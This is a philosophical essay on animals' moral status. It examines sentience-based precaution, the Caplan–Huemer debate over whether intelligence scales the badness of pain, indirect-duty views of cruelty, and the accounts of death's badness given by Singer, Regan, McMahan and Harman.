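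This answers the objection as far as suffering is concerned, but it doesn't address Chalmers's unfeeling Vulcan, which Birch believes would still have moral standing. Someone who agrees with Birch can hold that the capacity to suffer is *enough* for moral standing and give up only the claim that it is necessary.

A more practical worry is that people may be wrong about which animals can suffer. Someone who boils a crab alive, wrongly believing that it feels nothing, causes just as much pain as someone who knows better. Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* is largely about how to act when we might be making this kind of mistake. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) proposes replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the question of whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. To be a candidate, a being must have a realistic chance of being sentient,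 and there must be enough evidence about it to design precautions. An investigation priority does not meet this standard, but further research might change its classification.

Birch thinks it would be reckless to ignore the risk of suffering in candidates. He wants precautions to be "proportionate to the identified risks", as Tague quotes him, and he wants the public to debate what is proportionate. This approach has already influenced law. According to WellBeing International, Birch was lead author on a report about octopuses, crabs and their relatives that advised the British government as it developed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022.

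*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), by Andrews, Birch and Sebo, similarly holds that when there is a realistic possibility that an animal is conscious, it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal. It says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in other mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Jeff Sebo likewise argues in his book *The Moral Circle* (2025) that beings with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally deserve at least some consideration.

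Andrews says the three of them worked out the text with 39 scholars, and hundreds of other researchers later signed it. But a commentary in The Transmitter called the claims about evidence a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. If the commentary is right, fewer animals may qualify for precaution, but the ethical claim would still hold, because it applies only where the possibility is realistic.

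In a 2025 essay in *Science*, York University reports, the same three authors propose that when humans and other animals behave similarly, and conscious experience best explains the behaviour in humans, the behaviour could be evidence of consciousness in the animals too. Such evidence may be easier to find in animals that resemble us, so a lack of it in a little-studied insect is only weak evidence that the insect isn't conscious.

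Precaution easily rules out burning a beetle for fun, since a person who stops loses nothing worth protecting. It is harder to say which precautions are proportionate when they are expensive, as they might be for a farmer who has to control insects. In a recent commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for a better justification of why Birch gives priority to avoiding under-attribution, or treating a sentient being as if it were not sentient. He suggests that the justification should depend more on the domain. This seems reasonable, since a mistaken belief that insects feel pain would have different consequences from the same mistake about an unresponsive hospital patient.

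Another commentary, *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, points out that Birch identifies candidates mainly by pain-related criteria, although he agrees that sentience is more than pain. It recommends using those criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, and then using a broader framework to find out what else matters to the animal. Otherwise, a law might protect octopuses from painful slaughter but still allow people to keep them in bare tanks.

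### Whether unequal sentience means unequal status

The political philosopher Alasdair Cochrane holds in *Sentientist Politics* (2018) that all sentient animals have equal moral worth. In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez argues that they would not all count equally, even if we knew exactly which animals were sentient.

Cochrane bases moral worth on having interests, which he calls a binary property because an individual either has them or doesn't. He avoids basing it on moral agency because people have different amounts of agency, so worth might then come in degrees. Valadez replies, using an example from the philosopher Federico Zuolo, that having money is also binary, but some people have much more of it than others. Cochrane himself says that interests vary in number, strength and complexity.

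Valadez is right that a binary property doesn't guarantee equality, but a property can also vary in degree without making those who have it unequal. People vary in age, for example, but a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old each get one vote. Cochrane could likewise say that every animal above the threshold for sentience has the same worth. But a defender of moral agency could then say the same about moral agency, and Cochrane would lose his reason for rejecting it.

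Valadez also argues that sentience itself differs radically between species. He relies partly on research into self-awareness. In one experiment, a dolphin named Natua got food for correctly telling high sounds from low ones. The experimenters gradually made the sounds more alike and gave him a button that skipped to the next trial. He used it on the hard trials, which suggests that he knew when he was unsure.

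Natua's performance is good evidence that dolphins can monitor their own thinking, but it isn't evidence that they feel more than other animals. It seems relevant to Valadez because Cochrane describes sentient animals as aware of the world and their place in it. If sentience requires only feeling, a sentient animal might lack this ability to monitor its own thinking. Valadez's comparison of trauma is more relevant. He says that chimpanzees can suffer psychologically for life after early abuse, and that snakes and frogs probably can't.

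Valadez next argues against equal consideration itself. A gorilla and a ball python both have an interest in eating, but the gorilla has to eat for hours every day, while the python can go for months without food. How much a meal matters therefore depends on which animal it is for. Similarly, confinement usually harms a dolphin much more than a turtle. Valadez concludes that once we take these facts into account, equal consideration systematically favours some animals and "loses its egalitarian character".

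Singer can answer this well, because his principle gives equal weight to *like* interests, and a hungry gorilla's interest in its next meal is unlike that of a python that ate last week. If going without food would be worse for the gorilla, equal consideration requires feeding it first. The principle would stop being egalitarian only if it favoured the gorilla when both animals stood to lose the same amount.

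Some of Valadez's cases are harder for views based on rights. He imagines a family lost in the wilderness who will starve unless they catch fish. Cochrane allows them to kill the fish because a fish has a weaker interest in living than a person does. Valadez asks how this fits with Cochrane's claim that the fish has equal worth and that nobody should treat it as a thing for others to use. Francione's exception for necessity could cover the case too, but he would have to explain why it permits the family to eat a fish and not a stranger.

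Valadez proposes four levels of moral status: humans; "animal persons", such as great apes and dolphins; "animal selves", such as dogs and pigs; and simple sentient animals, such as toads and crabs. Animals at higher levels get more concern because they are vulnerable to more kinds of harm, lose more by dying and need more care to develop, not because they have greater value. We would still have obligations to crabs, though less extensive ones, so the proposal doesn't permit cruelty to them.

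Valadez's view is also closer to Singer's than it looks. He bases his levels on the principle that causing individual animals less harm is better than causing them more. If a chimpanzee and a toad faced the same harm, that principle would give us no reason to prefer the chimpanzee. The levels are useful mainly as a rough guide for laws and budgets, which have to deal with whole species. A law that always put chimpanzees first would sometimes get an individual case wrong, for instance by causing a toad severe pain to spare a chimpanzee mild discomfort.

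## Views that tie an animal's moral claim to reason or intelligence

On Singer's view, a toad's pain counts as much as a chimpanzee's if the two pains are equal. Two groups of writers disagree with him. One group thinks we can wrong only beings that can reason, which probably excludes both animals. The other thinks we can wrong any animal that suffers, but that suffering matters more in a more intelligent animal.

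### Cruelty without an animal victim

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held in the *Summa Contra Gentiles* that God provides for rational creatures for their own sake and for all other creatures for the sake of the rational ones. He concluded that people do animals no wrong by killing or using them. He argued that Bible passages that seem to forbid cruelty to animals are meant to protect people, because someone who is cruel to animals may become cruel to humans, and hurting an animal may also harm a human, such as its owner.

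In the best-known example of this approach, from Kant's lectures on ethics, a man has his old dog shot because it can no longer work. Kant thought the man does not wrong the dog but damages the kindness in himself that he ought to show to other people. Philosophers call the duty not to do this "indirect", because it concerns the dog but the man owes it to someone else.

Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that moral rules are the ones rational agents could not reasonably reject. In *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, another chapter of *The Animals Issue*, he argues that whether something is relevant always depends on a point of view. For example, who wins a tennis match is irrelevant to a spectator who just likes good tennis, but relevant to her friend who has a large bet on the result. A utilitarian looks at morality as an impartial, sympathetic observer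 would, and such an observer has no reason to care whether the sufferer can reason. A contractualist looks at it as a party to an agreement, and only beings that can reason can be parties. Carruthers therefore thinks Singer's argument has no force against a convinced contractualist.

Carruthers agrees with Singer about many cases, though. He thinks it would be wrong for doctors with too few dialysis machines to treat only the kidney patients who score high on an intelligence test, because patients with low scores could reasonably reject that rule. He also says that if chimpanzees mastered English, went to university and made friends there, it would be absurd to deny them moral standing. So he thinks being a rational agent matters, but intelligence beyond what that requires earns nobody extra consideration.

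On these views, differences in intelligence don't matter below that level either. A chimpanzee and a chicken both lack direct claims, and burning either of them is wrong because of the burner's character. Burning the chimpanzee might corrupt a person more because its face and screams are more like ours, but the resemblance would then explain the difference, and an unintelligent animal with a human-looking face would get the same protection. The license objection therefore doesn't apply to Kant or Carruthers.

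Defenders of these views have trouble explaining why burning a chicken would make someone callous when kicking a stone doesn't. If they answer that the chicken's pain is bad enough that a decent person has to mind it, then the pain already seems to be a reason against burning the chicken, regardless of anyone's character. They could instead say that people who get used to hurting animals happen to become more dangerous to other people. This gives the chicken's pain no importance of its own, but it makes the wrongness of cruelty depend on a psychological tendency that some people may not have.

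### Hsiao and the incorruptible slaughterhouse worker

The philosopher Timothy Hsiao accepts that some people lack this tendency, and he uses the point to defend factory farming. Puryear, Bruers and Erdős set out his argument and reply to it in *On a Failed Defense of Factory Farming*. Hsiao (2017) calls an act cruel if it reveals a corrupt character, or if it corrupts the agent in a way that makes them more likely to mistreat humans. Since he thinks animals have no moral standing, he concludes that cruelty to them is "person-specific". In his view, someone may be able to work in a slaughterhouse all their life and have nothing wrong with their character, so the work is not inherently cruel.

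Puryear and colleagues object that this definition covers too much. Taking bribes or embezzling from a rich employer may reveal a corrupt character, or make someone readier to mistreat people, but neither is normally cruel. They also imagine a man who cuts down Christmas trees for a living and wrongly believes that the trees suffer. He may well be corrupting himself by going ahead anyway, but he isn't being cruel to the trees. (Carruthers would probably say something similar about children who pull the wings off flies. He thinks that insects feel nothing, so he calls this a sort of play-acting for real cruelty.)

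The definition also seems to leave out real cruelty. Puryear and colleagues imagine Tom Thompson, who believes that animals are machines and beats a stray dog with a baseball bat for fun. They think the beating is obviously cruel, even though it may not change his character at all. But their own definition of cruelty covers sadism and callous indifference to great suffering, and Thompson wrongly believes he is causing no suffering. So it isn't clear that he is cruel even by their definition.

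In their second and better version, Thompson knows that the dog suffers, but he distinguishes so sharply between dogs and people that hurting dogs never makes him more likely to hurt people. They make the same point with a man who tortures wild boars for fun on a desert island. The torture doesn't affect his character, and he has no other human there to hurt. Hsiao could answer that the torture reveals a corrupt character even if it doesn't cause one. But this brings back the earlier problem, because it is hard to say what is corrupt about the man if he will never hurt a human and the boars' pain doesn't matter in itself.

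Hsiao challenges people who think that animal suffering matters in itself. Depriving a plant of water or an engine of oil harms it but isn't a moral harm, so he asks why starving an animal is different. Puryear and colleagues reply, as Singer does with his possum and tree, that only the animal has an unpleasant experience. Starving a small child is a moral harm even though the child can't reason about it, and starving an animal does much the same thing to the animal. This seems right, so Hsiao has to explain why the child's suffering counts. He answers that all humans have a "root capacity" for reason, including those who cannot yet reason or never will.

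Puryear and colleagues accept Hsiao's official conclusion that factory farming is not *inherently* cruel, since farmers might confine animals with deep regret if people had no other way to get enough to eat. But they think this shows very little. Tightening a vise isn't inherently cruel either, but it is cruel when someone's hand is in the vise and the person turning the handle doesn't care. Because most people can now eat well without factory farms, Puryear and colleagues regard running one today as callous.

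The license objection does apply to Hsiao's view, which implies that people may inflict great suffering on any animal without wronging anyone, as long as doing so wouldn't damage their own character. This permission isn't limited to less intelligent animals, because he thinks no animal has the kind of reason that matters. A Kantian can avoid this implication by insisting that willingness to cause pain for trivial reasons is always a fault, but must still explain why.

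### Steinbock's case for weighing human suffering more

Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, starts much closer to Singer. She agrees that nobody may refuse to take a being's suffering into account. In her view, pulling a cat's tail is wrong because it hurts the cat, and the cat's inability to reason or take responsibility is irrelevant. She defines cruelty as inflicting unnecessary pain and says it is wrong whether or not the victim is rational.

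Steinbock disagrees with Singer about which pain is necessary. Most people would call the unavoidable pain in an important medical experiment "necessary" if the subjects were animals, but not if they were humans who hadn't volunteered. She thinks this double standard needs a justification and has one.

Steinbock first tries to show that equal consideration has an implausible result: feeding starving children before starving dogs would be like a Catholic charity feeding hungry Catholics first. She thinks we would admire the charity if it fed all children first come, first served, but would feel quite differently if it applied that policy to children and dogs together. She might love her own dog far more than a child she had never met, but she would still feel guilty if she fed the dog and let the child go hungry. She doesn't treat this guilt as proof, because people can feel guilty about doing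 the right thing, as Huckleberry Finn did when he helped Jim escape from slavery.

The example also involves more than equal suffering. A starving child stands to lose a whole human life, which Singer thinks is worth more than a dog's, so his view also allows feeding the child first. A test of equal consideration would give the child and the dog the same discomfort, with nothing else at stake.

Steinbock then identifies three capacities that could justify the preference. Humans are responsible for what they do. They can also act on the thought that someone else's pain is a reason to help, whereas we can't reason with rats that invade a house and bite the children. Finally, humans want to direct their own lives, so even a well-treated slave suffers an affront that a horse does not. All three capacities require intelligence, and she follows the philosopher Kevin Donaghy in treating a minimum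 level of it as the cut-off. She uses this cut-off to answer Singer's point about inequality among people. We would reject a society that ranked its members by intelligence, but a minimum level could still matter.

These capacities explain why some treatment is worse for a human, but showing that the same pain is worse in a human requires a further argument. Steinbock bases one on the value of life. Singer agrees that a normal human's life is more valuable than an animal's because of what humans can do. Steinbock replies that people can't do those things while in severe pain, so anyone who values human life more should also care more about keeping humans free from suffering.

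Steinbock's argument works for pain that gets in the way of something. A person in agony for a month loses a month of work, friendship and thought, and that is a reason to relieve the person first. But this loss is a harm in addition to the pain. When a pain interrupts nothing, as in Lloyd's example of the stubbed toe, the argument gives no reason to count it for more in a human. And if two pains interrupted equally valuable things, we would have no reason to prefer either victim.

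The license objection does not apply to Steinbock's view. She denies that a lack of these capacities lets us treat animals "just as we like", and she thinks we would have to change how we treat them radically even if we gave their interests less weight than ours. But her view permits some painful experiments on animals that it would forbid on most people. She admits that some humans also lack the capacities, and she doubts that anyone can justify using a chimpanzee instead of one of them. Her view also does not support ranking the chimpanzee above the chicken, because both fall below her cut-off unless chimpanzees turn out to have the abstract concepts that morality requires.

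### Caplan's premise and the insects

Unlike Steinbock, Bryan Caplan says how much more human suffering counts. In his debate with Huemer, Caplan (2016) says the badness of suffering rises much faster than the sufferer's intelligence. Huemer had supposed for the sake of argument that a farm animal's pain was a thousandth as bad as a person's. Caplan thinks this still gives the animal's pain too much weight. If cows provided people with no enjoyment, he would sacrifice a million of them to save one creature of normal human intelligence.

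When the debate resumed in 2021, Caplan called this a moral premise that most people find highly intuitive, and supported it with *Star Wars* rather than deriving it from anything more basic. Viewers readily accept that killing Wookiees or Ewoks is wrong because they are intelligent, but that killing banthas is no big deal because they are just alien animals. None of these creatures is human, so loyalty to our own species can't explain the difference.

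That is a real advantage of the example, but it doesn't isolate intelligence, because Ewoks also have friends, families, plans and a village to defend. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, suggests changing the example from killing to torture, and bets that many *Star Wars* fans would object to torturing banthas for minor reasons. Caplan answers that people who consider it okay to kill a creature normally consider it okay to cause it a lot of pain too, since a week of severe pain is less bad for a healthy creature than death. A week of severe pain is usually less bad than death for a person. But many people accept painless slaughter and condemn torture, which makes sense if animals lose much less by dying than people do.

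Caplan's other argument is about insects. He cites one estimate that American cars alone kill more than 30 trillion of them a year. He argues that if their suffering mattered regardless of their intelligence, driving and building houses would be monstrous. We can't stop killing insects without ending civilisation, but we could drive 10% less, which Caplan would find easier than giving up meat. Hardly anyone thinks we are obliged to drive less, and most vegetarians don't think so either. He concludes that even these vegetarians must tacitly believe that the suffering of very unintelligent creatures barely matters.

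Part of Caplan's argument concerns vegetarians' sincerity. In *Reply to Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (including Bugs)*, he says that hypocrisy can give us "additional moral insight" when a debate is stuck. Huemer had pointed out that Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves is hardly a reason to think slavery was right. Caplan grants that it doesn't make slavery *probably* right, but thinks it slightly undermined Jefferson's case against slavery. Even that seems to give hypocrisy too much weight, since people often fail to act on moral views they sincerely hold, especially when everyone around them is doing the opposite.

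The more important question is why people don't mind killing insects. Many assume that insects feel nothing, and Huemer used to be confident of this too. He also argued that a sudden death on a windscreen might hurt less than a natural one, and is nothing like a lifetime in a cage. Caplan's *Ethics and Insecticide* introduces a recorded conversation between Huemer and Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who thinks insects are probably sentient. In it, Huemer says he hopes they are not but doesn't know. His uncertainty makes it harder for him to dismiss the argument on factual grounds.

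It doesn't make the intuition better evidence about intelligence, though. Adelstein, in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, imagines scientists discovering that every square inch of every wall is a separate being in unbearable agony. It would be silly to reply that this can't matter because everyone knows it is fine to build walls, since people formed that belief without knowing about the agony. Likewise, if people don't worry about harming insects because they think insects can't suffer, their attitude doesn't show what they would think about suffering in a creature of low intelligence.

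Caplan's example of mice avoids this problem, since few people doubt that mice can suffer. In his example, the only way to build a swimming pool is to bulldoze a den of mice, which then slowly die of starvation and exposure. Caplan thinks it is plainly fine to build the pool. Huemer says he would take the trouble to move the mice first, and Caplan replies that finding them all on a building site would be hard. Many people probably would build the pool, but it matters that the suffering is an unwanted side effect, out of sight and difficult to prevent. If the builder poured boiling water over the mice to save five minutes, far fewer people would say it was fine, even though the mice would be just as intelligent as before.

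### Huemer's curve

Huemer drew Caplan's theory as a graph, with intelligence along the bottom and the badness of a given pain up the side. The line starts at insects and stays almost flat as far as the cow. Somewhere between the cow and the typical human it rises steeply, until the same pain is about a million times worse. Then it turns almost flat again, so the pain of a genius such as Albert Einstein is hardly worse than a typical person's. In *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, Caplan accepted the graph as an accurate picture of his view, and he still does.

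Caplan needs the rise to come after the cow, because otherwise the pain of farm animals would count for nearly as much as ours. The rise also has to be enormous, because there are so many farm animals. Huemer's *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, a conversation between a meat-eater and a vegetarian, uses a figure of 56 billion land animals killed for food each year. If their suffering is a thousandth as bad as ours, that is like torturing and killing 56 million people a year, and if it is a millionth as bad, 56,000. The line also has to flatten after the human. Otherwise Einstein's headaches would matter far more than other people's, and it would be acceptable for aliens much cleverer than us to torture us for mild amusement.

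Huemer can't think of any reason why the badness of pain would depend on intelligence in this way, but he can easily see why people would want it to. Pain counts for little in all the animals we like to eat, counts for more before intelligence reaches our level, and stops gaining weight before anyone could use the theory to discount our own pain. He compares this with a slaveholder who holds that moral importance drops suddenly once skin is slightly darker than a suntanned European's. That theory is also consistent, but we would suspect that the slaveholder had designed it to suit himself.

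Caplan replies that skin colour is a physical trait, and that he finds it very intuitive that a being's moral value depends heavily on its mind and not on its body. This is a fair distinction between the two theories, but it only helps to explain why intelligence might matter at all. Huemer objects to the point at which extra intelligence starts to matter more. Caplan also says that anyone who rejects a demanding duty, such as giving all their spare money to the poor, could be accused of the same bias. He says he has tried to correct for bias and still concludes that animals "barely matter".

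Caplan is right that a convenient belief can be true, but the charge of bias still weakens his evidence. If people who profit from farm animals would judge the animals' suffering unimportant even if it mattered, their judgment is little evidence that it doesn't. The charge weakens Caplan's view more than it would a view with an independent argument behind it, because his rests on intuition.

### The scale at the bottom of the graph

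Readers of Huemer's post also objected that he had drawn Einstein noticeably to the right of the average person, when the two are almost identical compared with a cow or a grasshopper. The writer Gwern offered some evidence from a memory test in which people repeat a string of digits backwards. The average person manages about four, with a standard deviation of about one, and a genius might manage a few more, but not hundreds. If the gap between species is much larger than the gap within ours, the line can keep rising without giving Einstein a much stronger moral claim than the average person. Another reader noted that Huemer had left out monkeys, dolphins and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, which would fill in the suspicious jump between cow and human.

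Caplan thinks the gap between cows and people may be so large that even a straight line relating intelligence to the moral importance of pain would give results like his. But a straight line keeps rising, so aliens as far above us as we are above cows could treat our pain as Caplan treats a cow's. He chose a line that conveniently flattens instead. *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club Replies, Part 5* quotes a reader who says that only an arbitrary threshold could rule out the aliens, because any smoothly rising curve would eventually favour them if they were clever enough. The reader is not quite right, since a curve can rise smoothly towards a ceiling and never pass it, but someone still has to explain why the ceiling is at about our level. Caplan referred the reader back to the graph and said he knew no way to make this sound "less lame".

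The economist David Friedman, also commenting on Huemer's post, objected that intelligence has no natural unit. We can say that a human is more intelligent than an ant, but it is unclear what "a million times more intelligent" would mean. Without a unit, the shape of a graph plotting the badness of pain against intelligence depends partly on how we choose to score intelligence. Suppose a human's pain is a million times worse than a cow's, and we give the cow a score of 1. If we give the human a score of 2, the badness of pain rises very steeply between them. If we give the human a score of a million instead, it rises in proportion to intelligence.

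This is a good objection to calling the curve's bends "odd", and it counts equally against Caplan's straight line, which also needs a unit of intelligence. But changing the unit doesn't change how bad Caplan thinks each pain is. However we measure intelligence, he still holds that a pain is about a million times worse in a person than an equal pain in a cow, and hardly any worse in a vastly cleverer alien than in the person. Huemer's argument relies on those two claims.

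Steinbock's cut-off could explain the second claim. If what matters is being able to take responsibility and recognise other people's reasons, an alien who can do calculus in its sleep has no more of a claim than we do. Carruthers could say that we would reasonably reject any rule that let the aliens discount our interests. But on either account, intelligence matters only because it makes a being capable of morality, and greater intelligence adds nothing. Neither account explains why an equal pain would be a million times worse in a being with that ability. (Huemer's own suggestion is that simpler minds may be less conscious, which would make their pain less bad, though not a million times less in the case of a cow.)

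Huemer also argues against the idea that intelligence affects the badness of pain at all. If two people have equally bad headaches and there is only one aspirin, surely it shouldn't go to one of them for having a higher IQ. Caplan can agree, because on his graph the badness of pain doesn't vary with intelligence in that range. A better example is a patient facing surgery in a hospital that has run out of anaesthetic. The anaesthetist offers a drug that will make the patient temporarily very stupid but leave the pain exactly as it is, which would reassure nobody. Caplan could reply that the patient is still a normally intelligent being, only briefly impaired. He says something like this about babies, whose suffering he thinks matters more because they will normally become intelligent. But on that reply, the badness of a pain no longer depends on how intelligent the sufferer is at the time.

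### Burning a cat to light a cave

In Huemer's dialogue, the vegetarian asks about boys who set a cat on fire for the fun of watching it writhe. The meat-eater says this is wrong because animal suffering is a tiny bit bad, which is enough to make enjoying it wrong. The vegetarian then supposes that the boys instead need a torch to explore a cave, and that burning the cat is slightly more convenient than finding something else to burn. The meat-eater admits that this "does seem kind of messed up", but has no good explanation for why.

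Caplan has the same difficulty. His premise gives unintelligent animals' pain some weight, so causing it for no reason would still be wrong. But if the cat's pain is a millionth as bad as a person's, ten minutes of agony for the cat is no worse than a thousandth of a second of the same agony for a person. If nothing else counts against burning the cat, saving the boys a short walk would easily justify it. So the license objection applies to Caplan's view whenever the cruelty is even slightly useful to someone. It would not apply to a view on which the cat's pain was half as bad as a person's, or even a hundredth as bad, because the convenience of a torch would not come close to justifying pain that bad.

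Caplan could condemn the boys' callousness, as Kant would, but he would need to explain why it is callous to ignore something that, in his view, barely matters. When a reader asked which treatment of animals he considers wrong, he answered that he opposes the factory farming of primates, "if such exists".

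## The view that intelligence changes an animal's interests but not their weight

Someone can reject Caplan's premise and still think it is usually worse to kill a chimpanzee than a chicken. Singer and many others hold that equal pains count equally, whoever feels them, but that an animal's cognitive capacities affect what else it can lose. An animal can't have its plans cut short if it doesn't make any, or lose a companion if it doesn't form attachments.

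The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has examples of both kinds of loss. The primatologist Jane Goodall reported that Flint, a healthy eight-year-old chimpanzee, died three weeks after his mother. In a court case about captive chimpanzees, the researcher Mathias Osvath argued that a cage "would lose much of its power as punishment" for a being with no concept of itself, because such a being wouldn't connect one moment with the next. He thinks chimpanzees do connect them, and suffer because they expect their confinement never to end. Intelligence is only a rough guide to such losses, though, since an animal could be bad at puzzles and still bond with a partner for life.

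### Singer on replacing animals

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. If it is right, we may kill a happy animal if we replace it with an equally happy one that would not otherwise have existed.

Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, thinks this may be true of animals that are conscious but not self-aware. Such an animal has no desires about its future. When it falls asleep it expects nothing, and when it wakes it doesn't know that it existed before. If someone kills it painlessly in its sleep and another animal takes its place, none of its desires goes unfulfilled. A person who wants to finish a degree or have children loses something that a newcomer's happiness can't make up for. (Singer adds that if replaceability holds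 for animals, it must also hold for humans with similar minds, such as clones that scientists had engineered to stay at an infant's mental level and raised happily for their organs.)

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why the newcomer's satisfied desires couldn't make up for the dead person's frustrated ones. Singer answers that we have a reason to give water to thirsty people, but no reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them water. On this account, creating a desire and then satisfying it has no net value. He admits that this implies it would have been better if none of us had been born, since everyone has some unsatisfied desires. To avoid this, he suggests that some kinds of life have value that doesn't depend on anyone's desires.

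In a comment on Singer's chapter, Lori Gruen objected that even cows and chickens have interests that extend beyond the present. A cow who sets off for greener grass wants to reach it, and killing her on the way frustrates that desire. Singer largely agreed. He now treats foresight as a matter of degree, and thinks that painlessly killing such an animal is wrong, but less seriously so than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future. This view makes it much harder to call farm animals replaceable.

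Another problem is that death can be bad for people who have no plans. In *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, Harman (2011) imagines someone so depressed that she has no desires about the future, although her family is about to get her treatment that would work. She also imagines a person who enjoys life but lives entirely in the moment. Dying now would be bad for both of them, and Harman thinks the same may be true of an animal with a good future. Singer says he counts the desires people would have if they were calm and fully informed, which may explain why death would be bad for the depressed woman, but it is less clear what desires a cow would have if it were fully informed.

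### Regan's lifeboat

Regan also thinks that death is usually worse for a human than for a dog, but he doesn't think that either is replaceable. *The Case for Animal Rights* (Regan, 2004) distinguishes an individual's value, which is equal for every subject-of-a-life, from how much that individual loses by dying. According to the course notes *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan's Rights Theory*, Regan measures the loss from a death by "the number and variety of opportunities for satisfaction it forecloses".

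Regan's best-known example is a lifeboat with four adult humans and a dog, all of whom will die unless one goes overboard. Regan would throw out the dog, because death would harm any of the humans more than it would harm the dog. In a 1985 exchange with Singer in The New York Review of Books, he explains that he compares the harm to one individual with the harm to another and never adds harms together. He would therefore throw out a million dogs to save the four humans, or a million humans to save one dog if each of those humans had less to lose than the dog.

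Regan nevertheless wants to abolish all harmful experiments on animals. He sees no inconsistency, because the dog in the lifeboat was already in the same danger as everyone else, while a laboratory puts an animal in danger for the benefit of others. Singer replies by imagining a fatal virus that infects both dogs and humans. Scientists can save some of the infected only by experimenting on others, who will die. Nobody has forced the dogs into danger, so Singer thinks that if Regan would sacrifice the dog in the lifeboat, he should also allow the experiment, even on a million dogs to save one human. Singer also cites the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who points out that before pulling someone out of the water, we don't ask whether they fell or were pushed.

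Regan could answer that the researchers use the dog, while the people in the lifeboat don't. The researchers need infected bodies to study, but the people in the boat would be just as safe if the dog had never been aboard. This distinction fits his ban on treating animals as resources better than one based on how the dog came to be in danger, though it doesn't make drowning a million dogs any easier to accept.

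### McMahan's discount

If the badness of death depended only on how much good life it took away, the worst time to die would be right after coming into existence. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, finds this hard to believe. A newly conceived embryo has more life ahead of it than a twenty-year-old, but most people think the twenty-year-old's death is much worse.

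His explanation is that the embryo has almost no connection to the person who would enjoy that life. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan says that the strength of an individual's present interest in a future benefit or harm depends on how large it will be when it comes and how strongly the individual is connected now to its future self at that time. An individual has such a connection when it remembers an earlier experience, fulfils an earlier desire, or keeps a belief or character trait.

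McMahan thinks that most animals live mainly in the present. Death is therefore less bad for them than for us for two reasons: they usually have less good life to lose, and they are only weakly connected to it. This doesn't make their present pain any less bad, because the animal in pain and the animal with an interest in stopping it are the same animal at the same time. (His suggestion that lower moral status might make an animal's pain matter less is a separate one.)

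Suppose two beings each have a future containing 1,000 units of good. One is strongly connected to that future and the other only weakly. With invented numbers, we can compare a painless death with an hour of equal pain:

| | Strong connection | Weak connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good in the lost future | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strength of connection | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Badness of a painless death | 800 | 50 |
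| Badness of an hour of pain | 10 | 10 |

The first death is 16 times as bad as the second, but the pains are equally bad. Death is as bad as 80 hours of this pain for the first being and five hours for the second. (McMahan doesn't say exactly how the two factors combine. Multiplying them is the simplest way, and in reality the connection would vary over the animal's future.) The gap between the deaths is even larger if the less intelligent animal also has a shorter or less rich life ahead of it.

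### Cruelty and painless killing

The license objection doesn't apply to this view in cases of cruelty. If the second being's connection to its future fell from 0.05 to zero, the badness of its pain would still be 10, so its lack of foresight doesn't make burning it permissible.

The same applies to delayed cruelty, because McMahan also counts the interests that an animal will have later. Suppose someone fits a hen with a device that will burn her in a year. If she has little connection to herself a year from now, her present interest in avoiding the burn is weak. But she will have a strong interest in not being burned when the device goes off, and anyone deciding today whether to fit it has to take that into account.

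A form of the objection still applies to killing. McMahan says that if his account is right, painlessly killing an animal with no psychological connection to its future is much like preventing a similar animal from coming into existence, which few people think is wrong. If so, even a trivial convenience could justify killing it. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill a healthy animal for no good reason, however simple its mind, will reject this conclusion. But their premise is more controversial than the premise that cruelty is wrong.

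How much killing the view permits depends on facts about the animals. McMahan suspects that only very simple animals are wholly unconnected to their futures. He thinks pigs are more connected than cows, and cows more than chickens. Even farms that avoid causing suffering usually kill pigs at about six months and beef cattle at about three years, although pigs can live for about 15 years and cattle for 30 or more. McMahan doubts that the extra pleasure people get from eating meat instead of vegetarian meals usually outweighs the pleasure the animal loses. It may not outweigh even the pleasure the animal would have got from eating over the next month. The philosopher Lamey also starts from the time-relative account, and argues that killing harms even animals that can't form desires about the future, so it needs a justification.

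Regan's view permits much less killing than McMahan's. Regan agrees that a dog loses less than a human by dying, but he thinks this matters only in emergencies like the lifeboat case and does not justify farming the dog.

### Harman on pain and death

Elizabeth Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks it is hard to hold that animals' pain matters a great deal and their deaths matter little. She limits her argument to animals such as dogs, cats, cows and pigs. She argues against the belief, which she attributes to some supporters of "humane" farms, that causing an animal intense pain needs a justification but killing it does not.

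She argues that causing an animal intense pain needs a justification because the animal has moral status, and significantly harming any being with moral status needs one. Painlessly killing a healthy animal in its prime also harms it significantly, so that needs a justification too. Deafening a person clearly harms her, even though it only deprives her of hearing. This counts against the objection that death only deprives the animal of something good, and that failing to benefit someone isn't the same as harming them.

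McMahan could reject a different step by saying that death harms an animal only slightly. Harman replies with the example of Tommy, a sick horse. Without surgery, he will live comfortably for five years, suffer horribly for several months and then die. With surgery, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then live normally for another fifteen years. Operating is surely permissible. But Harman thinks McMahan's account can't explain why, because on that account Tommy has a fairly strong interest in avoiding pain now and no present interest in what happens to him in five years.

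McMahan has the same good answer here as he had about the hen. Tommy will be alive in five years whether or not he has the surgery, and his interest in avoiding agony will be strong by then. In a footnote, McMahan suggests that Harman could add the option of killing Tommy now. Tommy would then have that later interest only if he were not killed, so the answer would no longer work.

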